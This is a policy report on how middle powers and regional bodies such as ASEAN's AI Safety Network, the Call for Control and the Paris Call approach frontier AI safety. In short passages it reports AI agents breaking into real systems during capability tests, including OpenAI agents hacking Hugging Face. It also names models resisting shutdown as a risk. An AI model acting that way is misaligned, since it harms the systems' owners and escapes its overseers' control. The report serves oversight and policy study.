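# Regional partnerships among middle powers and the safety of advanced AI

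## Who are the middle powers, and what do they control?

In AI policy, a middle power is a state or bloc that hosts no developer of the most capable AI models but has enough market, regional or diplomatic influence to matter. Examples include Japan, Canada, Brazil and the European Union. Policy writers use the term "frontier models" for the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. A company trains such a model on very large amounts of data, and it can then write software, answer medical questions or operate a computer. Companies in the United States and China build most frontier models, so the governments of those two countries, the host governments, have the most legal control over how developers work. Other countries use the same models and face the same risks, including help for people planning cyberattacks or biological weapons, and systems that resist correction or shutdown.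 Over the past few years, many middle powers have begun to work together on setting safety standards, testing models and telling each other what goes wrong.

### An old label with a new meaning

The term "middle power" is much older than advanced AI. Higgott (2026), a political scientist who helped to shape its academic use, traces it to nineteenth-century Europe, where it meant the countries between the great powers. Robertson and Carr (2023), in *Is anyone a middle power?*, trace its modern use to the 1940s, when Canadian officials negotiating over the new United Nations argued that countries like theirs deserved formal standing because of their work for peace and economic stability. Canada and Australia failed to win the Security Council representation they wanted, but the term remained in use.

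That first sense was functional: a middle power was a state with a particular job in the international system. From the late 1960s scholars tried instead to rank states by material strength, but the rankings did not match the states usually called middle powers. Canada and Australia usually come somewhere between 8th and 15th in economic size or military capacity, well above the middle of 195 states, and Russia, Brazil and Iran ranked similarly but were almost never counted as middle powers. In the 1990s a behavioural definition took over, under which middle powers were the states that built coalitions, worked through institutions and acted as "good international citizens". Higgott, who helped originate this definition, now says it was overstated from the start and is out of date, because today's middle powers hedge between Washington and Beijing issue by issue. A further definition, based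 on identity, counts any state that claims to be a middle power. Robertson and Carr examined six self-described middle powers and concluded that scholars should stop using the term. Few have done so, and the Spanish defence ministry's strategic studies institute, IEEE (2026), repeats a Carnegie Endowment study's finding that there is still no agreed definition or list.

Writers on AI policy avoid much of this argument by asking only where a country stands in relation to the companies that make the models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate a model where it is developed, but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some say in how others deploy the model and what its developer must demonstrate.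 The analyst Anton Leicht had earlier used the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues dropped the wealth condition because it excluded Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, and Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for developers.

Schwab and colleagues use a threshold from Californian law to decide which countries host a frontier developer. A country does not count as a middle power if a company headquartered there has trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to outside estimates available on 30 July 2026. This can be checked, but it measures the computation used to train a model rather than the model's capabilities, so a developer that learned to use computation more efficiently could reach the frontier while staying below the threshold. The other half of the definition, having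 enough weight to matter, has no threshold. Schwab and colleagues scored their jurisdictions on economic, military, diplomatic and other indicators, but the scores run from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France with no gap between neighbouring scores wider than 0.55, so they don't show where the middle powers stop and the small states begin.

### The hard cases

The United Kingdom is an unusually well-placed middle power. Google DeepMind started in London and still does much of its research there, but its owner, Google, is an American company and has the final say over release, under American law. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey, counts DeepMind's research as Google's. Parliament could presumably regulate the work done in London, but Google could presumably move it.

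France is the closest call, because of Mistral, a French developer whose models fell below the 10^26 line in July. In October 2026 Mistral launched Large 4, its biggest model so far, with one trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and later that month Mistral published the weights for anyone to download. According to StartupCafe's *Startup-ul francez Mistral lansează un nou model de inteligenţă artificială*, a Romanian report drawing on CNBC, training took two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors. If each processor sustained 10^15 operations a second, a plausible rate for chips of this kind, the total comes to

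4,000 × 10^15 × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations.

That is about a fifth of the Californian figure, and about twice the 10^25 at which EU law presumes that a model carries systemic risk. The estimate is rough, but it would have to be about five times too low to change France's classification. Mistral concedes that the model trails the most advanced systems in some areas, such as programming. Canada's classification depends on the same test. Cohere, a Canadian company, trains and releases general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues place it below the threshold too. The category is therefore provisional, and if Mistral became successful enough, France and the European Union would no longer count as middle powers.

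The EU raises a different difficulty because it is a bloc, and some of its members appear alongside it on lists of middle powers. It belongs on those lists because it makes law that its members rely on. France and Germany, for example, have no binding statute of their own that puts duties on general-purpose AI, so they rely on the EU's. The bloc acts much less like a single power on funding. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes member states competing to host computing centres and over whose national champion leads. Large changes to the common budget also need every government's consent.

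Singapore's population and army are too small to make it a middle power, but it qualifies on other strengths. Its government has published detailed guidance on AI, it has one of the world's highest numbers of AI researchers per head, and it brought American and Chinese scientists together to agree on a list of safety research priorities, the Singapore Consensus. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for grant proposals, names Singapore among its examples, along with Switzerland and the Netherlands. *Capability club*, from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), includes India but leaves out all three as individual states. The lists differ partly because the two organizations want different things from the countries they name. ECFR is looking for partners that could help build models.

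### From training to harm

What a middle power controls depends on how far along a model is. The path has five steps.

| Step | What happens | Who decides | What a middle power can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer chooses data, computing power and safety tuning, and so sets what the model can do | The developer, within the host government's rules | Very little directly |
| Internal use | Staff test the model and use it in the company's own work | The developer, within the host government's rules | Very little, unless the developer invites it in |
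| Release | The developer sells access or publishes the weights | The developer; the host government can step in | Test beforehand by agreement; set conditions for its own market |
| Deployment | Businesses, public bodies and individuals put the model to work | The deployer, under local law | Regulate, buy on its own terms, or refuse |
| Harm | Someone suffers a loss, possibly in a third country | Nobody chooses it; local authorities choose the response | Investigate, punish, warn others |

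Training, internal use and the decision to release a model are upstream, and everything after the model becomes available is downstream. Schwab and colleagues illustrate why the difference matters with the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce this material depends on its training data and safety tuning, but people can use it to do so wherever the model is available. A country downstream can prosecute those people but cannot retrain the model.

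How a developer releases a model affects how much control it keeps. Stanford HAI found that developers offered 45 of 95 notable models from 2025 through an interface that keeps the model on the company's own servers, where the company can still change it or cut users off. Nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model. The government of the developer's country can also intervene. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic, an American developer, to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so, according to Brookings, it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls. Citizens of middle powers lost access, although their governments had no part in the decision.

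The steps are less separate in practice than in a table, because an AI system can cause harm before it reaches customers. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers published accounts of AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten rounds of testing.

### How few hands hold the upstream steps

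Frontier training needs enormous numbers of specialised chips, or "compute", and most of them are in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, estimated in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up there and about 10% in China, leaving some 18% for the rest of the world. Even that share overstates what other governments control, since a data centre in one country may belong to a company from another. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal shares of AI cluster performance when Epoch AI compared countries in May 2025.

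Investment is even more lopsided. Brookings, citing Stanford's estimates, puts private AI investment in 2025 at nearly $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure excludes much state-directed money. Brookings expects capital spending by the same five American companies to pass $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI. The EU's main response is a tender, opened on 30 July 2026, for up to seven large computing centres. It offers up to €10 billion of public money, and the EU hopes private investors will add €20 billion. The full €30 billion would be about 5% of what the five companies may spend in 2026.

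Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models released in 2025 from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from the UK, France and Canada. OpenAI alone released 19. The count uses a hand-picked database as of 12 February 2026. The database has grown since, and South Korea's science ministry now reports 59 models for the United States, 35 for China and 8 for South Korea. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", and according to Brookings the Korean models do not match the best American and Chinese ones. Some middle powers have a different kind of leverage because they make memory chips and manufacturing equipment that the American industry cannot do without.

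### What a safety institute does

Several governments have responded by building the capacity to examine models they did not make. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The UK pioneered these institutes, and eleven of the twenty jurisdictions in the study by Schwab and colleagues now have one or something equivalent. Their main tool is the evaluation, a structured measurement of what a model does. Testers might give a model practice computer networks with known weaknesses and count how many it breaks into unaided. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to get past the model's safeguards. In an uplift study, some volunteers attempt a task with the model's help and others without it, and the difference between the groups' results is used to estimate how much the model helped. A model that completes a dangerous task clearly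 has the ability, but a model that fails may also have it if the testers prompted it in the wrong way. Of the eleven bodies, only the EU's AI Office has powers to act on what an evaluation finds, while the others measure and advise.

### Why states pool their efforts

A middle power could do all of this alone, but it would be expensive. The Carnegie Endowment expected worldwide spending on data centres to reach almost $1 trillion in 2026, including some $670 billion from the largest American technology companies. Brookings estimated that the most likely European and national funding schemes for AI could provide only tens of billions. Testing costs far less than building, but a good evaluation still takes time and specialists to design, and a second institute can reuse it for much less than the first one paid. Institutes also have reason to share experts, because few people can judge whether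 a model would help someone make a pathogen, and the developers want to hire them too. It remains unclear how severe the shortage is in government, because Schwab and colleagues recorded the mandates of public bodies but not their staff or budgets.

Middle powers also have reason to cooperate because some risks cross borders. A country can ban a use of a model at home and still be attacked by someone abroad using the same model, so it benefits when its neighbours take precautions and warn it early about incidents.

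Acting together also gives middle powers more bargaining weight, because a developer can ignore the requirements of one modest market more easily than those of ten markets with the same requirements. The best-known statement of the general point is *Davos 2026* (Carney, 2026), a speech that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, gave to the World Economic Forum that January. He argued that the old rules-based order had ruptured and that a middle power negotiating alone with a great power does so from weakness, competing with others to be the most accommodating. The speech's most quoted line was "If we're not at the table, we're on the menu." Carney also argued that shared investment in resilience is cheaper than every country building its own fortress, and he proposed different coalitions for different issues instead of one fixed bloc.

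Carney said very little about AI in the speech. He mentioned it among Canada's domestic investments and in one sentence on foreign policy, about working with like-minded democracies to avoid being forced to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers" (hyper-scalers are the giant cloud companies). He did not mention testing models or safety standards. Within weeks, ECFR had applied his argument to AI and urged the EU to lead a club of middle powers that would begin with shared research and computing, rather than safety. It judged that most middle powers cared more about innovation than regulation, and cited the light-touch approaches of Japan and India. By the autumn, Astralis Foundation and a partner had offered around $10 million for work on how middle powers could help make the development of advanced AI safer.

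## What have regional organisations agreed on AI safety?

Carney's coalitions would each form around a single issue, but most middle powers also belong to older regional organisations that neighbouring states set up for trade or security. Several of these organisations now work on AI. In October 2025, the leaders of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose eleven members include Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Singapore, agreed to establish an ASEAN AI Safety Network (AI SAFE). ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, called it the world's first AI safety network with regional endorsement in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026). AI SAFE is separate from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which safety institutes on several continents test models together.

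### The guides that came first

ASEAN's first guide on AI left out the models that now cause most concern. Digital ministers meeting in Singapore in early 2024 released the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, which Kao describes as a baseline standard for the region. According to VOV World, a Vietnamese state broadcaster, the ministers meant it for organisations that design, develop or deploy "traditional AI technologies" for commercial, non-military purposes. Traditional AI here means systems that sort, score or predict, such as one that ranks loan applicants. The guide did not cover generative AI, which produces text, images or sound and includes nearly all frontier models.

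At the same meeting, the ministers promised in ASEAN's *Singapore Declaration* (2024) to work together on generative AI and to create a Working Group on AI Governance, which Singapore chairs. According to *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance*, a page from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, the group dates from March 2024, and in January 2025 the ministers gave it the job of leading and coordinating ASEAN's work on AI.

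An expanded guide, approved in 2025, covers generative AI. It addresses risks such as false answers and deepfakes, and advises governments on testing, incident reporting and safety research. Frontier models fall within its scope only because they generate content. The category takes no account of how capable a system is, so it includes both modest image generators and models that could help someone hack a power company. A third document, the *ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap*, gives governments steps for putting the principles into practice between 2025 and 2030.

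None of these documents is binding. *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* (Tupaz, Huesca and Bayongan, 2026) notes that adoption and enforcement depend on each member state's discretion and capacity. American and Chinese developers have even less reason to read the guides than companies in the region do. In a joint statement published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, Japanese and ASEAN digital ministers agreed to work out how ASEAN's two guides correspond to the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a voluntary code that the G7 wrote for organisations developing advanced AI. The comparison could show ASEAN officials which of the code's provisions for developers are missing from their own guides, but developers could still decline to follow them.

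### What the leaders agreed in October 2025

Malaysia chaired ASEAN in 2025 and wanted an AI safety institution as well as guidance. The region's digital ministers endorsed the proposed network that January, and Malaysia's digital ministry then ran a feasibility study and consulted the other members, according to *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025), a statement from MyDIGITAL, the agency that hosted the work. ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration on the network in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October. In its opening lines, they reaffirmed their interest in AI's "significant potential" and in mitigating its risks (ASEAN, 2025).

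Those risks were mostly ones that people in the region already face. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, an analysis written for civil society groups, mentions misinformation, fraud and cross-border harms, as well as the members' uneven technical capacity. Under the declaration, AI SAFE would share knowledge, coordinate research, bring different disciplines together and support national and regional safeguards. The Malaysian government also lists training and promoting safer AI use. Neither list includes testing models or obtaining access to them before release.

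AI SAFE would also work below the level at which decisions are made. It would support two existing groups, the Working Group and the ASEAN Digital Senior Officials' Meeting, where civil servants prepare business for the digital ministers. The leaders left the ministers to decide how it would operate and who would pay for it, and asked Malaysia to draft a proposal for the ministers to endorse. They made participation voluntary and non-binding, and promised to respect national sovereignty.

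The leaders allowed civil society groups, universities and companies to take part, along with ASEAN's Dialogue Partners, the outside governments with which it has formal ties. These partners include Japan, Australia, the EU and both host governments, the United States and China. AI SAFE could therefore accept experts, money or test access from either host government, but the arrangement obliges neither to offer them.

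### What exists in late 2026

Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, expected the ASEAN AI Safety Network to begin work in Kuala Lumpur in early 2026, with a secretariat to coordinate programmes and joint activities, according to The Sun's *Malaysia spearheads formation of Asean AI Safety Network*. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) reported that by December 2025 the plan included a governing council of senior officials. The digital ministers met in Hanoi from 12 to 16 January 2026 and endorsed the leaders' declaration. The next day Gobind confirmed that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, as The Star reported in *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL*.

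The planned opening date then moved. In May, Superamanian (2026), in a presentation on ASEAN's AI strategy, still expected AI SAFE to open in 2026. Kao told an audience in Shanghai on 18 July that it "will be formally established within this year". As of early December, there is no public record of a launch, a budget, staff, a scale of member contributions, a test of any model or any guidance issued in AI SAFE's name. Malaysian officials may well be preparing some of these, but for now AI SAFE consists of a declaration, a host city and an outline of how it would be run.

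ASEAN's priorities also changed with its chair. Malaysia had made AI SAFE one of its priority economic projects for 2025, while the Philippines, which took over in 2026, chose AI for small businesses. In the economic chapter of their May 2026 statement, ASEAN's leaders welcomed a planned AI hub for small firms and a new digital masterplan but did not mention AI SAFE (ASEAN, 2026). They also welcomed ASEAN's first shared computing facility, which delivers 4.2 petaflops, or 4.2 × 10^15 operations a second. That is roughly a thousandth of the estimated computing power behind Mistral's Large 4. The comparison is loose, because engineers measure petaflops at different levels of numerical precision, but the facility is plainly for research and not for building frontier models. Its limited computing power matters less for testing, since an institute can examine a model that runs on the developer's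 own servers.

The AI declaration that leaders adopted at their November summit in Manila was also about small firms. Asianet Newsable's *ASEAN Leaders Back New AI Declaration to Boost MSME Digital Growth* describes measures on affordable tools, training and internet connections, and encouragement to strengthen "voluntary frameworks" for governance. Ministers also signed the legally binding ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement on 14 November. *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes* (Ranosa-Joshi, 2026) reports that it is due to take effect 180 days after the signing, which would be mid-May 2027. Most of the agreement concerns electronic payments, digital identity and the movement of data, but it also includes AI as a subject for cooperation.

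ASEAN's work on cybersecurity shows what it can do when someone funds it. On 14 October 2026 Singapore promised S$30 million over five years for the ASEAN-Singapore Cybersecurity Centre of Excellence, on top of the S$30 million it had spent on regional training over the previous eight years. Lianhe Zaobao's *我国未来五年再拨3000万元 加强亚细安网络安全韧性*, a report in Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper, says the centre has trained more than 2,200 people since 2019 and will now teach them about AI-related attacks too. ASEAN also has a regional computer emergency response team, launched in Singapore in October 2024, which members use to share warnings. Singapore, a rich member, hosts both and gives the centre steady funding. Malaysia has offered to host AI SAFE.

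### Consensus, capacity and two large partners

ASEAN decides by consensus, so each of its eleven governments can block a decision. This helps to explain why the October 2025 declaration has voluntary terms, which a reluctant member could accept without having to do anything. Consensus also makes agreement on hard questions very slow. ASEAN and China have been negotiating a code of conduct for the South China Sea for more than two decades, and The Business Times' *PM Wong urges swift conclusion of substantive South China Sea code* reported in November that they still had not settled whether it would be binding. Consensus can still produce binding rules. Members accepted obligations in the digital economy agreement because easier trade and payments benefit all of them. Duties on AI developers offer no such direct benefit, and a government that hopes to attract those developers' data centres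 might see the duties as a disadvantage.

Unequal capacity among members has the same effect. Malaysia designed AI SAFE so that every member could take part, whatever its stage of development. A programme that suits both Singapore, which has its own safety institute, and Laos has to start with training and general principles. More demanding work then goes elsewhere. When Australia announced a digital package for ASEAN on 16 November, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, backed cooperation on AI testing and safety standards, and the ASEAN body he named was the Working Group. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave few details of how his government would fund or carry out the package, according to The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026). His government is preparing a law for early 2027 that would require companies to allow independent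 evaluations of their models, so Australian officials will have to work out what makes a good evaluation whatever ASEAN does.

Japan is the other main partner on safety. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, announced a Japan-ASEAN AI Safety and Security Partnership in Manila on 17 November, according to Daily Tribune's *Japan pledges stronger ASEAN ties on security, trade, AI* (2026). 72news.ru's *Япония и страны АСЕАН осудили политику экономического принуждения* (2026), a Russian summary of a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo, says the partnership involves exchanging information and good practice. It is too new to have produced anything.

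China offers more tangible help, though less of it concerns safety. On an earlier visit to Shanghai, in 2025, Kao had welcomed a China-ASEAN AI centre (Anuar, 2025, *ASEAN To Establish AI Safety Initiative*). At the Manila summit, Wong welcomed a Chinese proposal to make 2027 the Year of ASEAN-China AI Cooperation. Anwar Ibrahim, Malaysia's prime minister, said that China had agreed to transfer AI technology and provide more training to Malaysia and other members, according to an Egyptian news report (Sada El-Balad, *اتفقنا مع الصين على التعاون في مجال الذكاء الاصطناعي ونقل التكنولوجيا*). Malaysia, which will host AI SAFE, also asked to work with China on governance and regulatory safeguards (The Star, 2026, *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails*). Kao has spoken of closer coordination with China on "safety norms".

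ASEAN's other partners are moving closer to the United States. Within a day of Malaysia's appeal to China, Australia and Japan joined a US-led declaration on securing AI supply chains, which China dominates. An AI safety body that serves all eleven ASEAN members will find it hard to publish unfavourable test results for an American or Chinese model if some members depend on the company or country behind it. Sharing sensitive findings would be even harder, because a Western institute would have to consider whether they might reach China, and a Chinese institute would worry about them reaching the West. Training courses raise none of these problems, which is another reason to expect AI SAFE to begin with them.

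Some in the region see the US-China rivalry as a reason for ASEAN to do more on its own. Phar and Li (2026) argue in *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own* that an AI hotline between Washington and Beijing would help the two superpowers manage their crises but leave Southeast Asia exposed to the collateral damage. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, called in November for an independent ASEAN policy on AI. But an independent policy would need money and specialists, which now come largely from Singapore and from outside ASEAN.

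### Other regions

In July 2024, the African Union's Executive Council endorsed a *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* for the union's 55 member states. The strategy creates no legal duties. The union can bind members that ratify its conventions, but its convention on cybersecurity and data protection, adopted in 2014, did not come into force until 2023. Nordic and Baltic digital ministers signed a declaration on AI in May 2018 and agreed to cooperate on skills, data and ethical guidelines. Latin American and Caribbean governments made political declarations in Santiago in 2023 and in Montevideo in 2024. The six states of the Gulf Cooperation Council share an advisory guide to the ethics of using AI. None of these texts has more legal force than ASEAN's. Where Nordic and Baltic states have binding duties for general-purpose AI, those duties come from EU law.

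Their finances are less alike. African governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund from public, private and charitable sources. The plan is on a very different scale from AI SAFE's, and the money will be hard to raise. The Nordic Council of Ministers already has a common budget and has helped fund New Nordics AI, a centre that promotes responsible use of AI in companies and public services. In Latin America, the regional development bank, CAF, worked with UNESCO to convene the meetings that produced the declarations. Gulf states are putting enormous sums into AI, but the largest are national, with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates each paying for its own data centres and models.

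In most of these cases, the expertise is also national. New Nordics AI relies on organisations such as AI Sweden and AI Finland. Chile's national AI centre coordinates Latam-GPT, a language model that institutions from across the region are building together. Kenya and Singapore take part in international joint tests as individual countries.

The regional texts are mostly about AI in general rather than frontier models in particular. The African strategy treats AI mainly as a means of development in farming, health and education, although it also calls for technical standards on safety. The Santiago declaration follows UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which applies to all kinds of AI systems. In September 2026, Finland and Norway launched a separate statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", to address frontier models directly.

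### Neighbours or capable partners?

Language is one reason for a middle power to work with its neighbours on AI safety, although it might do better to choose partners by what they can do if regional bodies have so little technical capacity. At their January 2026 meeting with Japan, many ASEAN ministers stressed the need for AI that reflects their own languages and cultures, according to The Nation's *Japan backs ASEAN’s needs-driven AI development initiative*, and Japan agreed to help Cambodia develop a model in Khmer. Safety tests also need to cover local languages. A developer that has trained a model to refuse dangerous requests in English may have checked far less carefully whether it refuses them in Khmer or Lao, and the people best placed to test this live in the region. Neighbours that share a language can also share the cost of writing test questions. This argument is stronger in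 Latin America, where most countries use Spanish or Portuguese, than in Southeast Asia, where most ASEAN members have a national language of their own.

Singapore also has a selfish reason to pay for its neighbours' training, because their markets are connected. Nine ASEAN states have linked their instant payment systems, so a shopper can pay across a border by scanning a code. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister in charge of cybersecurity, pointed out in October that an attack on one country's payment, telecommunications or cloud provider would now reach the others.

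Southeast Asia's scam industry is a stronger example of why regional membership is useful. Criminal groups run large scam centres in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, and generative AI can help them write convincing messages in many languages or imitate the voice of a victim's relative. A partnership that chose its members by technical skill would probably leave out all three countries, even though police would have to act there.

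Other dangers, such as a frontier model that can help someone make a pathogen or that resists being shut down, depend little on geography. To test for either, an institute needs specialists, a secure place to work and a developer willing to give it access to the model. A neighbouring country without these adds little to the testing, and can slow it down if the group must agree before acting. For this work, Singapore has more in common with the UK or Japan than with most of ASEAN.

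Singapore can test models with distant institutes and also train officials in neighbouring countries, but passing on what it learns is harder. A developer may share a model's weaknesses with one trusted institute on condition that it keeps them confidential, leaving the neighbours with general advice at best. Singapore already leads the Working Group and will chair ASEAN in 2027, so it could at least turn the public results of joint tests into guidance that ministries in member states such as Laos can use. As chair, it will also have to manage the Year of ASEAN-China AI Cooperation, which is supposed to take place the same year.

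## What do alliances across regions promise, and who stays out?

Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) at the United Nations on 21 September 2026. The text published at the launch listed 22 leaders, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, though some reports counted 21 countries. Singapore was the only ASEAN member whose leader was on that list. The other signatories included Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Germany, Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, but no Latin American country. None of the countries on the list hosts a frontier developer. Accounts differ on who has signed since, including whether France has.

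### What the Call for Control asks

The initiative grew out of messages and meetings between a few leaders. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, invited Carney by text, and Carney accepted within ten minutes, according to the Wall Street Journal report *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026). Around the same time, Carney was discussing AI regulation with France's president, Emmanuel Macron, whose government wanted the UN Security Council to take up AI and security. But Macron's name was not on the Call when it was published.

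Incidents that came to light in July had made the subject urgent. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, and Anthropic and Meta then revealed similar break-ins by their own models. The leaders mentioned such events in their opening lines without naming the companies.

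They made demands of three groups. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluations. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

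Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The agency's inspectors account for uranium and plutonium under agreements with states. The Call does not specify what an AI inspector would measure or what thresholds would apply. Carney has proposed another body, for "technology stability", that would help set norms and constraints.

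The leaders asked companies to make testing mandatory, but a company can only bind itself, and it can later drop the commitment. Governments can require testing by law, though the paragraph addressed to them does not include that request. Testing before deployment would not have prevented the July incidents, because they happened during tests. Independent evaluators might have noticed that a test environment was badly sealed, but only if the developer had let them examine it.

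The Call is not binding, and it does not propose slowing AI development, although the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slower pace earlier that month. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it creates neither a UN agency nor a testing regime, and that governments would have to negotiate both. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the Call on the day of its launch and urged member states to explore the proposed institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

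### The Paris Call brings in companies

On 9 November Macron hosted a meeting at the Élysée Palace, with many participants on video, where six governments signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. All except France had signed the Call for Control at its launch. The main addition this time was ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Japan's Sakana AI and Britain's Synthesia signed although their governments did not. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that Google and Meta stayed away. No Chinese developer is on the list.

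*Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) contains more specific commitments than the Call for Control. Its signatories will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework would cover misuse, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, as well as loss of human control. The signatories also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. A ministry with no testers of its own could then use the published findings to compare two models. However, the signatories could withhold a lot under the term "non-sensitive", since a developer or a government may regard most details of a hacking or weapons test as sensitive.

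The signatories also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have established or recognised, throughout a model's life and with independent evaluation. This promise covers the upstream steps, which the Call for Control hardly addresses. But companies already have to obey the law where they operate, so the promise adds something only when an authority recognises a standard without making it compulsory. The authority for OpenAI's and Anthropic's upstream work would be American, and the American government did not sign.

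Macron also named sharing alerts about serious incidents as a priority, and Stanciuc reports that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms. The declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it is too weak. Less than a month after the signing, it is too early to tell whether the companies will publish anything they would otherwise have kept private.

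### Agreements between a few governments

Smaller agreements can include practical detail that a statement by twenty leaders cannot. On 12 November the British and Norwegian ministers responsible for AI signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026). On safety, the UK's AI Security Institute and AI Norway, the Norwegian government's AI body, would share good practice on testing, exchange knowledge of what advanced models can do, and bring in both countries' cybersecurity agencies. The rest of the statement covers computing, defence, research funding and international governance.

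The ministers committed only to "explore" all this. Their statement creates no rights or obligations and does not promise Norway access to any model. The work depends on the resources each side has available. The institute in London tests models under its own agreements with developers, and Norwegian officials may learn a good deal from its methods without getting access to the models.

Britain already had a similar partnership with Canada. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) mentions a June 2025 agreement between the two countries' safety institutes. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then the UK's technology secretary, announced a wider plan to work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada on AI security. Other governments had become interested after the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and found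 that it could exploit security weaknesses. *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Kendall promised to publish best practice in July on how to evaluate models, and insisted that the plan would not weaken ties with the United States.

The government abolished Kendall's ministry that summer. Of the four countries, Germany and Canada then signed the Call for Control at its launch, Canada and France signed the Paris Call, and Britain signed neither.

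| Arrangement | Signatories | Concrete duties | Deadlines | Enforcement | Is a frontier developer or host government bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | None; it asks companies, governments and UN members to act | None | None | No |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups | Set up a common evaluation framework, publish non-sensitive findings, follow standards that national authorities set or recognise | None | None of its own; it relies on national authorities | OpenAI and Anthropic made voluntary promises; no host government signed |
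| UK-Norway statement, 12 November 2026 | The two governments | Explore cooperation and stay in contact | None | None; it expressly creates no obligations | No |
| UK plan with France, Germany and Canada, April 2026 | None; a British minister announced it | Publish British guidance on evaluating models | July 2026 for the guidance | None | No |

### Why the others stayed out

The American government objects to the whole idea. Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not move towards global governance, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met that week and agreed on a hotline for high-risk incidents, but Trump ruled out closer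 cooperation because the United States was "leading by a lot". The government has not refused to talk, though, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting.

China, by contrast, called for a global framework based on consensus, with an important role for the UN, through its ambassador Fu Cong at the same Security Council meeting. Fu also attacked "exclusive small circles" in technology, aiming at Pax Silica, a US-led group that tries to make Western supply chains for AI and chips less dependent on China. Beijing therefore has no objection in principle to the third demand in the Call for Control. It may prefer institutions it helped design, and in July it founded one, the World AI Cooperation Organization, as The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* notes.

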